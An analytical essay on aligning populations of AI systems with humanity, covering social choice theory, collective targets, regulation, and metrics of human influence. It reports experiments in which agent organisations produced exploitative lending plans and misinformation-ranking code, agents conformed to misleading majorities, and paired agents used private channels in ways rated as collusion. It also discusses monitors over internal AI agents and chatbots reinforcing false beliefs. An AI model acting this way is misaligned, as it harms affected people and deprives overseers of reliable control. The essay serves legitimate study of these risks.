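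Each of the three AI policies does disadvantage somebody. A halt might delay a medicine, and open release might help a criminal. But this doesn't prevent humanity from being a principal. A company is a principal even though its shareholders disagree and its decisions regularly disappoint some of them. LaCroix argues that "the values of humanity" are nearly empty, but he counts only what everyone shares, and groups can also form a will by voting or bargaining. His question is still a good test of anyone who claims that a system serves humanity, because they should be able to name who loses.

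### Counting how much people care

One way around Arrow's theorem is to give up the restriction to rankings. Suppose the three voters score each policy from 0 to 100.

| | Open release | Licences | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 80 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Chloe | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Total | 120 | 180 | 150 |

Licences win, and there is no cycle. But Chloe believes that AI could kill her children, and she may object that her 100 represents more than Ana's. If her scores count double, the totals become 140, 180 and 250, and a halt wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies adding up welfare with a theorem by John Harsanyi. Under plausible assumptions, a group's preference must be a weighted sum of its members' preferences, but the theorem doesn't supply the weights. The paper also shows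 how to limit the harm to any person or group, but somebody has to choose that limit too.

Developers have a practical reason to ask for scores. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no training method that learns only which of two answers people prefer can always find the model they like most. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. Suppose that when one answer is better by a tenth of the scale, a person picks it 73% of the time. If each person makes one comparison, in the worst case every method achieves at most about a fifth of the best possible average satisfaction. Scores would help, but they also give people a reason to exaggerate.

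### Bargaining or drawing lots

Ana, Ben and Chloe could also negotiate. They might allow open release of small models, license larger ones, and halt work on the largest until testing improves. A bargain gives up Arrow's independence condition, because the outcome depends on what people think of other options, including what happens if the talks fail. If companies may release anything until there is a law, Ana gets her first choice by refusing to agree, so she can demand a lot. People would still have to settle who takes part and what happens without a deal. Future generations can't take part and have no bargaining power.

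A lottery would not require one definite ranking. Here, a fair lottery would give each policy a one-in-three chance. Liu and colleagues studied a training method based on such lotteries and found that the model keeps using several answers exactly when no single answer beats all the others, which helps preserve minority views. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider picking one person at random and following that person's wishes. This gives nobody a reason to lie, but it makes one person a dictator for each decision. Lotteries suit a chatbot that answers the same question many times, but few people would accept one on whether to halt AI, and the losers would probably demand another vote.

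### Keeping to what most people share

A third reply is to drop completeness, the part of the consistency condition that requires the group to rank every pair of options. Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering does this, and so does the survival standard in ARCHES.

Requiring unanimity would leave almost no principles. Even if 99% of people supported a principle, a random panel of 1,000 would unanimously support it only about once in 23,000 tries. A high threshold is more realistic, and it can prevent cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. With three options, requiring more than two-thirds support for each comparison is enough. If all three comparisons in a cycle had that much support, fewer than a third of people would reject each one, so at least one person would accept all three, which is impossible if each person's ranking is consistent. With *k* options, the threshold is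 (*k* − 1)/*k*, so 100 options would require more than 99% support.

The majorities among Ana, Ben and Chloe are exactly two-thirds, so under this rule the group has no view on any of the three comparisons. But if companies are already releasing their models, an AI that waits for agreement leaves Ana's policy in place. The voters may all want humanity to survive and still disagree about which policy makes that most likely.

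It would also help to drop the "any rankings" condition and look for questions on which people's rankings share a pattern. If Chloe ranked the policies by strictness, with licences second, licences would beat both alternatives. But nobody can assume such a pattern in advance, and an organiser could create the appearance of one by leaving out awkward options.

### Agreeing on how to decide

People could also accept whatever a fair procedure produces, as Gabriel and Keeling propose for choosing principles. They would then give up the idea that the group had a consistent ranking before it decided. Großmann finds this approach more plausible than a single correct set of values, but thinks it replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process.

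If the three voters know each other's rankings, choosing the order of the votes amounts to choosing the policy, so their preferences about the order form the same cycle as their preferences about the policies. The best response is to agree on procedures for many decisions at once, before anyone knows who will benefit. People accept courts and elections partly for this reason.

LaCroix worries instead that people with more power, expertise or information will have more influence than others over any real procedure. He adds that even a legitimate decision may lead to a badly specified goal or a system that nobody can inspect. This is true, but it also applies to decisions by a single company, which we still treat as a principal.

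### Which collective principals survive

The least plausible version of a coherent human will is a single complete, fixed ranking of outcomes that an AI could discover and maximise. Voting can't be relied on to produce such a ranking, one person's principles may contradict each other, and people's wishes may change while the AI is studying them. Adding up welfare does produce a ranking, but only after somebody has chosen the weights, so it isn't something humanity already wanted, even if it is good policy.

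None of the theorems refutes coherent extrapolated volition, since the AI Yudkowsky proposes acts only where people's corrected wishes agree. How much those wishes would agree is an open empirical question. The problem Carroll and colleagues raise is harder for the proposal, because predicting what people would want after fifty more years of growing up requires deciding which influences on them during those years are legitimate.

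Two more modest versions of the idea are easier to defend. In the first, humanity shares a few objections, such as an objection to extinction. In the second, humanity decides by accepted procedures, as a country does through its parliament, though no such body exists yet for the whole world. An AI could not work out from either version which policy to support for Ana, Ben and Chloe. But if it respected both, it could still refuse to help anyone forge the votes, hide one of the options, or use a chatbot to change Chloe's mind without her knowledge.

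## Whether a population-level target adds anything to aligned models and good laws

A sceptic could accept that humanity shares a few objections and some procedures, and still see no need for a separate target for the whole population of AI systems. On this view, preventing vote forgery, for example, would require only aligned models that refuse to do it and an ordinary law that bans it.

### The redundancy objection

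Suppose every AI system does what its principal wants, and institutions settle conflicts between principals and hold people accountable for the harm they do to others. The sceptic claims that anything that still goes wrong must be a failure of a model or an institution, so "ecosystem alignment" would not refer to any separate problem.

The claim that aligned models and sound institutions are enough is true by definition if "sound institutions" means institutions that prevent every harm AI systems can cause together. But then nobody could tell whether the institutions were sound without examining the systems together. A more useful version of the claim is that we can test each system separately, rely on general laws against things like fraud and negligence, and miss nothing important.

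Suppose a country has a million electric cars, and each owner has an AI agent that charges the car when electricity is cheapest. A car draws 7 kilowatts, so if they all start charging when the price drops at 1 a.m., they draw 7 gigawatts. The grid has only 5 gigawatts to spare, so there is a blackout, even though every agent did what its owner wanted and nobody broke a law.

The sceptic can reply that the country needs a better law. It does, but that law would have to keep the total below 5 gigawatts, which is a target for the whole population of agents. The sceptic is right that the target need not be separate from good laws, but lawmakers still need it to write them.

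The example is invented, and real groups of aligned agents might rarely cause such trouble. Three teams published relevant experiments in 2026.

### Organisations built from one model

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main tests used its Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published constitution. In ten of the twelve tasks, a simulated consultancy wrote a business proposal. The researchers based these tasks on actions by US federal agencies against companies. The other two were to write software that recommends news articles and software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

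In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25%. In its data, the most profitable borrowers were often poorer households and members of certain minorities, who paid more late fees and refinanced more often. A single agent refused to help target them and suggested fairer loans. It scored 7 out of 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. An organisation of agents proposed finding customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records that would help the bank defend itself to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

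Across the ten proposals, single agents running Claude Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than the organisations. Part of this gap was because single agents refused more often and a refusal counts as ethical, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. AI models did the scoring, so Shen and colleagues also had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, these raters gave single agents 0.72 and organisations 0.38.

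The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow jobs, and an agent that only had to project revenue seldom thought about the borrowers. Some agents objected, but their colleagues ignored them and stopped including them in emails. In one run of the news task, an agent wrote in the documentation that the software should minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked misinformation first. Of the 50 articles this software recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% for a single agent's software.

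Results from a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, give the sceptic some support. The table shows how much lower organisations scored than single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendation | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In the first two tasks, the newer model nearly closed the gap. In the news task, it improved single agents and organisations equally, so the gap stayed the same. A company that tested only single agents would have missed this difference between the tasks. The two OpenAI models in the study showed no general gap, but this isn't very reassuring, because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even as a single agent, and agents running GPT-5 Mini often failed to send each other correctly formatted emails.

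### Groups that follow the majority

In a simpler experiment, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested agents, mostly in groups of 50, on 100 pairs of opposing opinions (*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*). At each step, one agent saw a list of what all the others supported and chose a side. The agents had no memory and were not told to agree.

If *m* is the share of the group supporting opinion A minus the share supporting B, the chance that an agent chooses A is close to

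½[1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Here *h* is the model's own leaning toward A and β is how strongly it follows the majority. A group can stay stuck on the side its members don't favour if β is above 1 and *h* is smaller than

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

When β is 2, this limit is about 0.27. If *h* is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time, but an agent in a group where 95% support B chooses A only 6% of the time. The group therefore stays with B for a very long time. If *h* were 0.3, an agent in a divided group would choose A 77% of the time, and the group would return to A from any starting point.

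For Google's Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the range where a group can get stuck. The figure was about 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. Temporary outsiders can also cause a group to get stuck. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50 discussing whether to classify people by gender self-identification or biological sex. The group switched sides and didn't switch back after the 35 had left. When the topic was renewable versus non-renewable energy, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

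These results are less alarming than the paper's title suggests. An agent counts as aligned here if it holds its model's usual opinion, and some of the pairs of opinions were choices like cats or dogs. A group's shift from preferring cats to preferring dogs is harmless, and on serious questions the usual opinion might be the worse one. The sceptic can also point out that a researcher could estimate β and *h* by showing a single agent made-up lists of opinions, and then predict what a group would do. That would be a test of one model, but a researcher would think of running it only if they were already worried about groups.

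Better models may not fix this problem. De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, so an upgrade like the one that helped the consultancy could make a group easier to tip.

### A private channel for two agents

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had teams of agents cooperate on jobs such as dividing up software tasks, then gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they use it against the others. The pair did better relative to its teammates in 11 of the 19 models tested, but a count at least that high would occur about a third of the time if the channel made no difference. The average advantage was 0.31 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment didn't detect an effect on what agents did.

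The study did detect an effect of the private channel on what the agents said. Another AI model read the conversations and rated signs of collusion from 0 to 5, and the private channel raised the average rating by about half a point. The increase is small, and some of the messages look like ordinary teamwork. In one, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work.

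Nakamura and colleagues then ran more tests on GPT-4.1 Mini and found a significant advantage for the pair. They treat the finding as exploratory because they had picked this model for its large first result. Großmann cites the study as showing that private communication can lead agents to pursue conflicting goals and reduce the group's performance. That claim is stronger than the statistics support for agents that nobody told to collude.

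### Were the members aligned?

None of the three teams showed that its agents were fully aligned before they interacted. In the consultancy, single agents that agreed to write a proposal averaged only 5.75 out of 7 for ethics. The sceptic can also argue that an agent that ignores a colleague's ethical objection was never aligned, so the fault was in the model.

This defence saves the sceptic's claim that aligned models are enough, but only by making the population-level test part of the definition of "aligned". If "aligned" includes behaving well in every group an agent might join, developers can't certify a model without testing it in groups.

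A better experiment would start with agents that pass individual tests for the relevant weaknesses, such as yielding to a false majority or dropping an ethical rule when given a narrow job. If organisations of these agents still did worse than single agents, the sceptic would have to explain what the individual tests had missed. If the organisations did as well, developers could rely more on testing models separately, at least for similar tasks.

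### The regress argument

Großmann uses the same experiments to make a different argument. If a model's alignment is supposed to justify deploying it, that alignment has to hold when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If we need a second notion of alignment for groups, it hasn't held. The second notion has the same problem, because groups interact with people, institutions and other groups. He concludes that alignment "does not compose" and that people have to establish it again at each level.

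Shen and colleagues' consultancy illustrates the later steps. Suppose its owners fixed every fault in the organisation, so that the agents together did exactly what the consultancy wanted. The agents might still help a bank exploit its borrowers if the consultancy wanted that.

However, the argument is a weaker objection to collective targets than it seems. Some properties carry over from members to groups. If no agent in a hospital ever sends a patient's name to an outsider, neither does the group. A weaker rule, that no agent may send enough information to identify a patient, doesn't carry over, because one agent might send a postcode, another a date of birth and a third a diagnosis, which together could identify the patient. Designers can sometimes choose rules that carry over. With Opus 4.5, ethical behaviour also nearly carried over in two of the three settings, so "does not compose"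 is better read as "does not always compose".

The best reply to Großmann is that a check can be useful without being the last one. Engineers test the steel for a bridge and then the finished bridge. The second test is worthwhile even though it doesn't guarantee that traffic will flow well through the city. His argument does show that a collective target can't settle the matter for good. But he calls collective alignment an important extension, and the continuous monitoring he wants instead of one-time certification is compatible with targets at several levels.

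The regress also weakens the sceptic's case. If good behaviour doesn't reliably carry over from models to groups, tests of individual models can miss problems that arise in groups, and somebody has to look for those problems at the group level.

The regress might end with the largest possible group, consisting of all AI systems, people and institutions, because it would have no other group to interact with. Its members and their values would keep changing, partly because of AI, so a target for this group would still need regular revision. The target would also be so broad that a failure to meet it wouldn't indicate what to fix.

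### Who could act

A target is of little use unless someone can act when the group misses it. Whoever controls the whole group can usually change something. One team of researchers had that control in each of the three experiments, as OpenAI did over the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

| Problem | Who could act | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with narrow jobs forget about ethics | The company that assembles the team | Put the ethical limits in every assignment and test the team as a whole |
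| Agents follow a misleading majority | The platform that shows them each other's opinions | Stop a few very active accounts from looking like a majority |
| Two agents collude in private | The operator of the system | Read the private channel and check agents' claims against shared records |
| Lawful actions add up to a harm | Possibly nobody | Limit the total, if a law gives someone the power |

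Nakamura and colleagues tested both remedies in the third row, and each significantly reduced collusion. The developer could also train a better model, which would help with the first row but perhaps not the second.

The governance graph that Pierucci and colleagues propose could fill the gap in the last row, but only in a market that has adopted it, and no company can impose it on its rivals.

Governments already pursue targets for things they don't fully control. The US federal government limits the concentration of certain pollutants in outdoor air, and each state has to write a plan for meeting the limits. No state controls all the cars and factories within its borders, and wind carries pollution in from elsewhere. Still, when the air exceeds a limit, it is clear which government has to produce a better plan. AI agents can cross borders more easily than air pollution, and Großmann points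 out that a system may be legal where its owner runs it and illegal where it has its effects. A national plan might therefore miss many of the agents that matter.

### The European Union's "systemic risk"

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mixes the two approaches. It covers *systemic risk*, which includes serious harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. But it ties this risk to the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models and places the main duties on the companies that provide them. Regulators presume that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can designate others. Each provider must evaluate its own model, assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create, and report serious incidents.

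This design makes sense because a provider is easy to identify, understands its model better than anyone else, and can pay a fine. The provider can also test teams of agents built on its model, and Shen and colleagues' results suggest that it should.

A provider can't easily assess a risk that depends on its competitors. Suppose five companies supply the agents that charge the million cars, with 200,000 cars each. Each company's agents draw at most 1.4 gigawatts, well below the 5 gigawatts the grid can spare. Each company could honestly report that its model can't overload the grid, but together their agents would draw 7 gigawatts. The blackout might not even count as a systemic risk under the Act, because charging a car at the cheapest hour doesn't take a powerful model.

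The Commission is better placed than any provider to see the overall pattern because it can compare information from all of them. It can also require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. But these powers apply to one provider at a time, and in this case no provider has a faulty model to withdraw. A grid regulator would probably deal with the problem sooner, using rules unrelated to AI.

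### Blurred responsibility and unowned harms

A population-level target could weaken accountability. If everyone is responsible for aligning the ecosystem, a company whose agents cause harm can blame the ecosystem. Shen and colleagues saw something similar among their agents. Reviewers tended to approve work without looking for conflicts, and the researchers suggest each agent may have assumed alignment was someone else's responsibility.

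Suppose the consultancy's proposal will cost borrowers $10 million, and a $3 million review would prevent this. If the consultancy is liable for all the harm, it will pay for the review. If a court divides the liability equally among the consultancy, the bank, the model's developer and two software suppliers, each expects to pay $2 million, so none of them has enough reason to buy the review alone. They could share its cost only if they negotiated in advance.

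The opposite problem arises when nobody is liable for a harm. If no company is liable for the blackout, even a very cheap precaution may not be worth paying for. A company that delayed its customers' charging would annoy them without preventing the blackout, because the other four companies' agents would still draw 5.6 gigawatts.

Which drawback is larger depends mostly on whether one organisation controls the agents. If one does, it should answer for what they do together, and describing them as an ecosystem would mainly give it an excuse. Some harms that involve many parties also have an obvious culprit. Großmann describes a small group of hackers who get permissible help from an AI system, such as explanations of unfamiliar software, until they can break into a target they couldn't breach before. The help matters, but the hackers still commit the crime.

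Harms that no one is responsible for are the greater concern when many companies' systems interact and each company behaves acceptably. Even then, a target can make responsibility clearer rather than blur it. A regulator could divide the 5 gigawatts into five shares of 1 gigawatt and make each company liable for exceeding its own. If every company kept to its share and the grid still failed, the regulator would have to explain why it had set the shares too high. This arrangement fits Großmann's demand that those who deploy agents or give them resources remain identifiable and accountable.

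The method works because electricity is easy to measure and divide. Nobody could divide the public's trust in the news, or people's influence over their culture, among five chatbot companies. The redundancy objection is strongest for targets like these, because a law can't assign shares of them and a company can't tell when it has used up too much. A government could still make an agency responsible for monitoring them, but the agency would first need a way to tell whether they were getting better or worse.

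## Whether alignment of an ecosystem can be measured

The grid regulator in the electric-car example can read the load off a meter. Load is a good metric for four reasons. It tracks what people care about, since too much load causes a blackout. The data exist. A company can't easily fake its reading. And when the load gets too high, somebody can delay some of the charging.

An agency responsible for people's influence over the economy, culture or the state has nothing comparable. It would have to use partial indicators, most of which fail at least one of these tests.

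### Indicators for the economy, culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate indicators for each societal system. For the economy, they would track labour's share of GDP, AI's share as a separate category, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much these systems spend without supervision. Their cultural indicators include how much widely consumed content comes from AI and how common and deep people's relationships with AI are. For the state, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts, policy and security. They would also measure the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether citizens can understand their laws.

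Labour's share of GDP has the best data. In the US it has stayed around 60% for more than a century, so a large and lasting fall would stand out. But it measures pay for human work, which is only one source of influence. It could fall because oil became more expensive, or stay at 60% while workers spent their days carrying out instructions from AI systems.

AI's share of GDP is harder to define. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 for a contract and pays $20 for the AI system that drafted most of it. Measured by payments, AI's share is 2%. But if she could have earned only $400 in the same time without the system, it arguably contributed $600, or 60%. If the price of the system fell to $5 while she came to rely on it more, the first figure would drop to 0.5% even though the second could rise.

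The complexity of legislation is also easy to mismeasure. A one-page law would look simple even if it let an AI system write all the detailed rules.

### When two indicators disagree

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year, so each billion is 1% of GDP. AI then replaces half of the paid work, and the government taxes AI companies to make up the lost wages. For simplicity, output stays the same and households spend everything in the first three rows.

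| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| Government transfers | $0 | $30 billion |
| Other household income | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Consumer spending | $70 billion | $70 billion |

Labour's share has fallen from 60% to 30%, while consumer spending is still 70% of GDP. An agency would report no change if it tracked only spending, but might report a disaster if it tracked only wages.

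Both figures are correct. Companies still have as much reason to make what people want, but workers have lost much of their ability to bargain by withholding their labour. Averaging the two changes would hide this difference, because it would give a 25% fall in "influence", the same as if both had fallen by a quarter. Adding a third figure, the share of household spending that the government pays for, would be more informative. This has risen from zero to 43%, so people now depend much more on the government. None of these figures measures whether people can still vote that government out.

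### How much of its own research AI leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the index uses a scale designed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI performs large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading" the work, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

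By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

A rise that large in six months is hard to dismiss, but the exact figure calls for some caution because Anthropic assessed its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. Outsiders may soon be able to check the figure, since Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to bring in third-party evaluators with access comparable to its employees'. These evaluators could rate a sample of the same records.

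The index also measures work rather than decisions. If a researcher chooses what to investigate and Claude does the other 99 tasks in the project, Claude leads 99% of the tasks, but the researcher may have made the most important choice.

Anthropic's monitoring figures are more informative about control. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of their decisions. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a person. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two per thousand transcripts, so people would be reviewing about one transcript in every one to two million. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses violations. Evaluators could find out which by planting known violations and counting how many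 the monitor catches.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose other measures, including capital's share of spending on AI research. This is the laboratory's version of the labour share. Auditors can check it against the accounts, though it would also rise if computer chips became more expensive. They also want to know whether automation speeds up AI capabilities more than safety work. Anthropic gives a partial answer for one week in July, when safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development.

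For now, outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes these voluntary releases as patchy.

### A study of 1.5 million chats

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of disempowerment in actual chatbot use. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations. A small model removed irrelevant ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in three categories.

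| Category | What could go wrong | Example of a severe case | Chats with signs that it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | Claude's moral judgements replace the user's | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that depend on personal values | The user asks Claude what to do in many areas of life | 0.018% |

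The ratings mostly concern the *potential* for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user really values or does next. Among the three categories, severe potential was most common for reality distortion, at 0.076% of chats, or about one in 1,300. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily. Moderate or severe potential in any category appeared in about 8% of chats about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

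The last column counts only cases with visible signs, such as a user who sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, because people who regret something may never return to the chat to say so.

The rates for severe cases are reported to three decimal places but are less certain than that. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would meet it on any test set with fewer than one severe case in 20. If the model wrongly rated one harmless chat in 2,000 as severe, such mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The first step also misses more than a tenth of the relevant chats, which lowers the measured rates. Sharma and colleagues say their method isn't precise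 enough for definitive rates. They also had data from only one company's product and couldn't follow users from one chat to the next.

In a separate set of over 500,000 chats that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase may have causes other than Claude getting worse. If models improved and users had fewer ordinary failures to complain about, troubling chats would make up a larger share of the feedback. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

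The study's main limitation for ecosystem alignment is that it examines how well people understand their situation and follow their own values, but not how much influence they have. A barista could hold accurate beliefs, act on her own values, and still have no say in how her city changes. Sharma and colleagues recognise this difference, but they see a connection with gradual disempowerment through teams of people and AI. If such teams outcompete people working alone, but their work reflects their human members' values less well, more of the economy and culture will drift away from what people value.

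### Measuring power in bits

Formal measures are meant to quantify influence directly, as the difference a person's choices make. Suppose a mayor can order her town's AI system to build a library, a clinic, a pool or a park.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment* in 2005. It is the *channel capacity* from actions to outcomes, meaning the most information that someone's choice of action can carry about what happens next:

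max [*H*(outcome) − *H*(outcome | action)].

*H* is uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. The first term is an observer's uncertainty about the outcome, and the second is what remains of it once the observer knows the action. The maximum is over all the ways the mayor could mix her orders.

If each order produces what she asked for, the order determines the outcome, and her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the system instead builds a car park whenever she orders a pool or a park, only three outcomes are possible. She can make them equally likely by ordering the library a third of the time, the clinic a third, and the pool and park a sixth each. Her empowerment is then log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

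POWER, a measure by Turner and co-authors (2021), is the best result someone could achieve, averaged over many possible goals. If each outcome's value to the mayor is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best of four outcomes is worth 0.8 on average, and the best of three is worth 0.75.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could reach. Leaving aside a discount for delay, their measure is

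log₂ Σ *C*²,

where *C* is the probability of reaching a goal and the sum covers every goal the person might have. Squaring the probabilities gives reliable control more weight than unreliable control.

| What the mayor's orders do | Empowerment | POWER | Heitzig and Potham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each order produces what she asked for | 2 bits | 0.80 | 2 bits |
| Pool and park orders both produce a car park | 1.58 bits | 0.75 | 1.58 bits |
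| One order produces a library or a clinic, another a pool or a park, by coin toss | 1 bit | 0.62 | 0 bits |
| Every order produces a car park | 0 bits | 0.50 | 0 bits |

In the last row, POWER is still 0.5, because the mayor might happen to want a car park. Oberman objects that POWER mixes up control and luck, and that it depends on a guess about which goals are likely. Empowerment avoids both problems but doesn't depend on goals at all, so a mayor who could choose among four equally bad car parks would have 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham's measure also accounts for human limitations. If the mayor doesn't know what her orders do, she is less likely to reach her goals, and her score falls.

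For whole populations, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine individual scores in a way that favours equality. In the simplest version, two people with *a* and *b* bits have a joint score of

−log₂(2⁻ᵃ + 2⁻ᵇ).

Two people with 2 bits of power each have a combined score of 1. If one has 4 bits and the other none, the score is about −0.09, and giving the first person more power could never raise it above zero.

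This measure would discourage an AI system from serving only the powerful, but it has drawbacks as a statistic. A thousand people with 2 bits each score about −8 in total, so comparing towns of different sizes requires an adjustment. A more serious problem is that the number of options people have indicates little about how important those options are. For example, a free choice among a million films counts as about 20 bits, while a choice between two governments counts as 1.

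An ordinary voter doesn't decide between governments either. If other people's votes look like coin tosses, she has about a 50% chance of getting whichever of two governments she wants, which adds ½² + ½² = 0.5 to the sum in Heitzig and Potham's formula. A permanent ruler whose identity she already knew would add 1² + 0² = 1. Abolishing elections could therefore raise her score, at least until the ruler began to put her other goals out of reach. Electorates have power that their members don't have individually, and a measure that starts from individuals can easily miss it.

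Heitzig and Potham designed their measure as an objective for AI systems, which would calculate it from a model of the world and of how people behave. Nobody has such a model of a country, and Heitzig and Potham leave estimation at scale and empirical tests to a companion paper.

### Goodhart's law

According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. A software company that wants to look advanced could raise the share of its code that AI writes. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed on its blog that even if that share reached 90%, engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

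Companies could skew the R&D Automation Index in either direction. A company might want a high figure to show investors, or a low one if regulators began to inspect any laboratory above 30%. It could lower its figure by having an employee approve each step, which would reclassify AL4 work as AL3 even if the employee approved the steps without reading them.

Users' approval is a poor guide as well. Sharma and colleagues found that chats with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Users who showed signs of regretting something they had done rated their chats below average, but those who had apparently come to believe something false did not. A company that trained its model on these ratings alone might make the problem worse while its satisfaction figures improved. The standard preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested,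 which was also trained to favor honesty and harmlessness, did not strongly encourage or discourage answers that risked distortion.

A company could easily meet a target for the distortion rate itself without helping anyone. Suppose 100 of its 1,000 chats are about relationships and have a distortion rate of 8%, while the other 900 have a rate of 0.5%. The overall rate is 1.25%. If the number of other chats doubles, the overall rate falls to 0.89%, although the expected number of affected chats rises from 12.5 to 17. Publishing the number of chats and the distortion rate for each subject would prevent this. A company could still train its model to avoid phrases the rating model flags, so an auditor should keep some of the tests secret.

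### Nothing to compare with

A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting that somebody chose. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that humanity has no such explicit objective, no defined authority to set one, and no deliberately designed way to correct course. Sienicki and Sienicki define a gap between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to control them, but they accept that neither has an agreed scale, so writing the gap as a subtraction is only shorthand.

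Even much narrower measures lack a baseline. Friends, horoscopes and newspapers also confirm people's false beliefs, and it is hard to say whether 0.076% is high without knowing how often they do. Researchers could get a rough comparison by applying the same ratings to advice people give each other on public forums.

Indicators without an absolute reference point can still be useful if they show change over time, but measurement has to start early. Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude chats only for a limited period, so the study of trends had to rely on feedback data. Similarly, a government that starts measuring only once AI drafts most of its rules will have no record of how its officials worked before.

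### Telling assistance from displacement

The same figure can result whether people are gaining influence or losing it. An AI system that writes to a legislator may help someone make her case better than she could have alone, or it may send an opinion she never held. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish these cases among the open research questions.

Two definitions already in use disagree about people who can no longer navigate without a tool. Oberman describes a driver who gradually stops checking her assistant's directions until she can no longer find the route alone, and counts this as a loss of control. Sharma and colleagues say that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS hasn't been disempowered, because she can still get where she wants to go. Oberman's definition concerns what a person could secure if the assistant turned against her, while Sharma and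 colleagues' concerns what happens to her now. An agency would need to choose between these definitions before collecting data.

In institutions, a test can help show whether officials still make the decisions or leave them to AI. Suppose a council accepts 98% of its AI system's planning recommendations. The officials may agree with the recommendations or may have stopped reading them. An auditor could insert 50 faulty recommendations, withdraw them before they took effect, and count how many the officials rejected. If they rejected 45, they were probably still making the decisions, but if they rejected only three, the council had handed its planning over to the system, whatever the law said. The auditor could also ask the officials to decide some cases unaided, to find out whether they could manage without the system.

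### What could be collected now

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that the data infrastructure for tracking AI's impact is struggling to keep up. The table applies the four conditions to the main candidates.

| Metric | Latest value | Does it track influence? | Do data exist? | Does it resist gaming? | Who could act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of GDP | About 60% in the US, as cited in January 2025 | Partly: bargaining power | Yes | Fairly well | Governments |
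| Consumer spending | About 70% of US GDP, from the same source | Partly: buying power, whatever its source | Yes | Fairly well | Governments |
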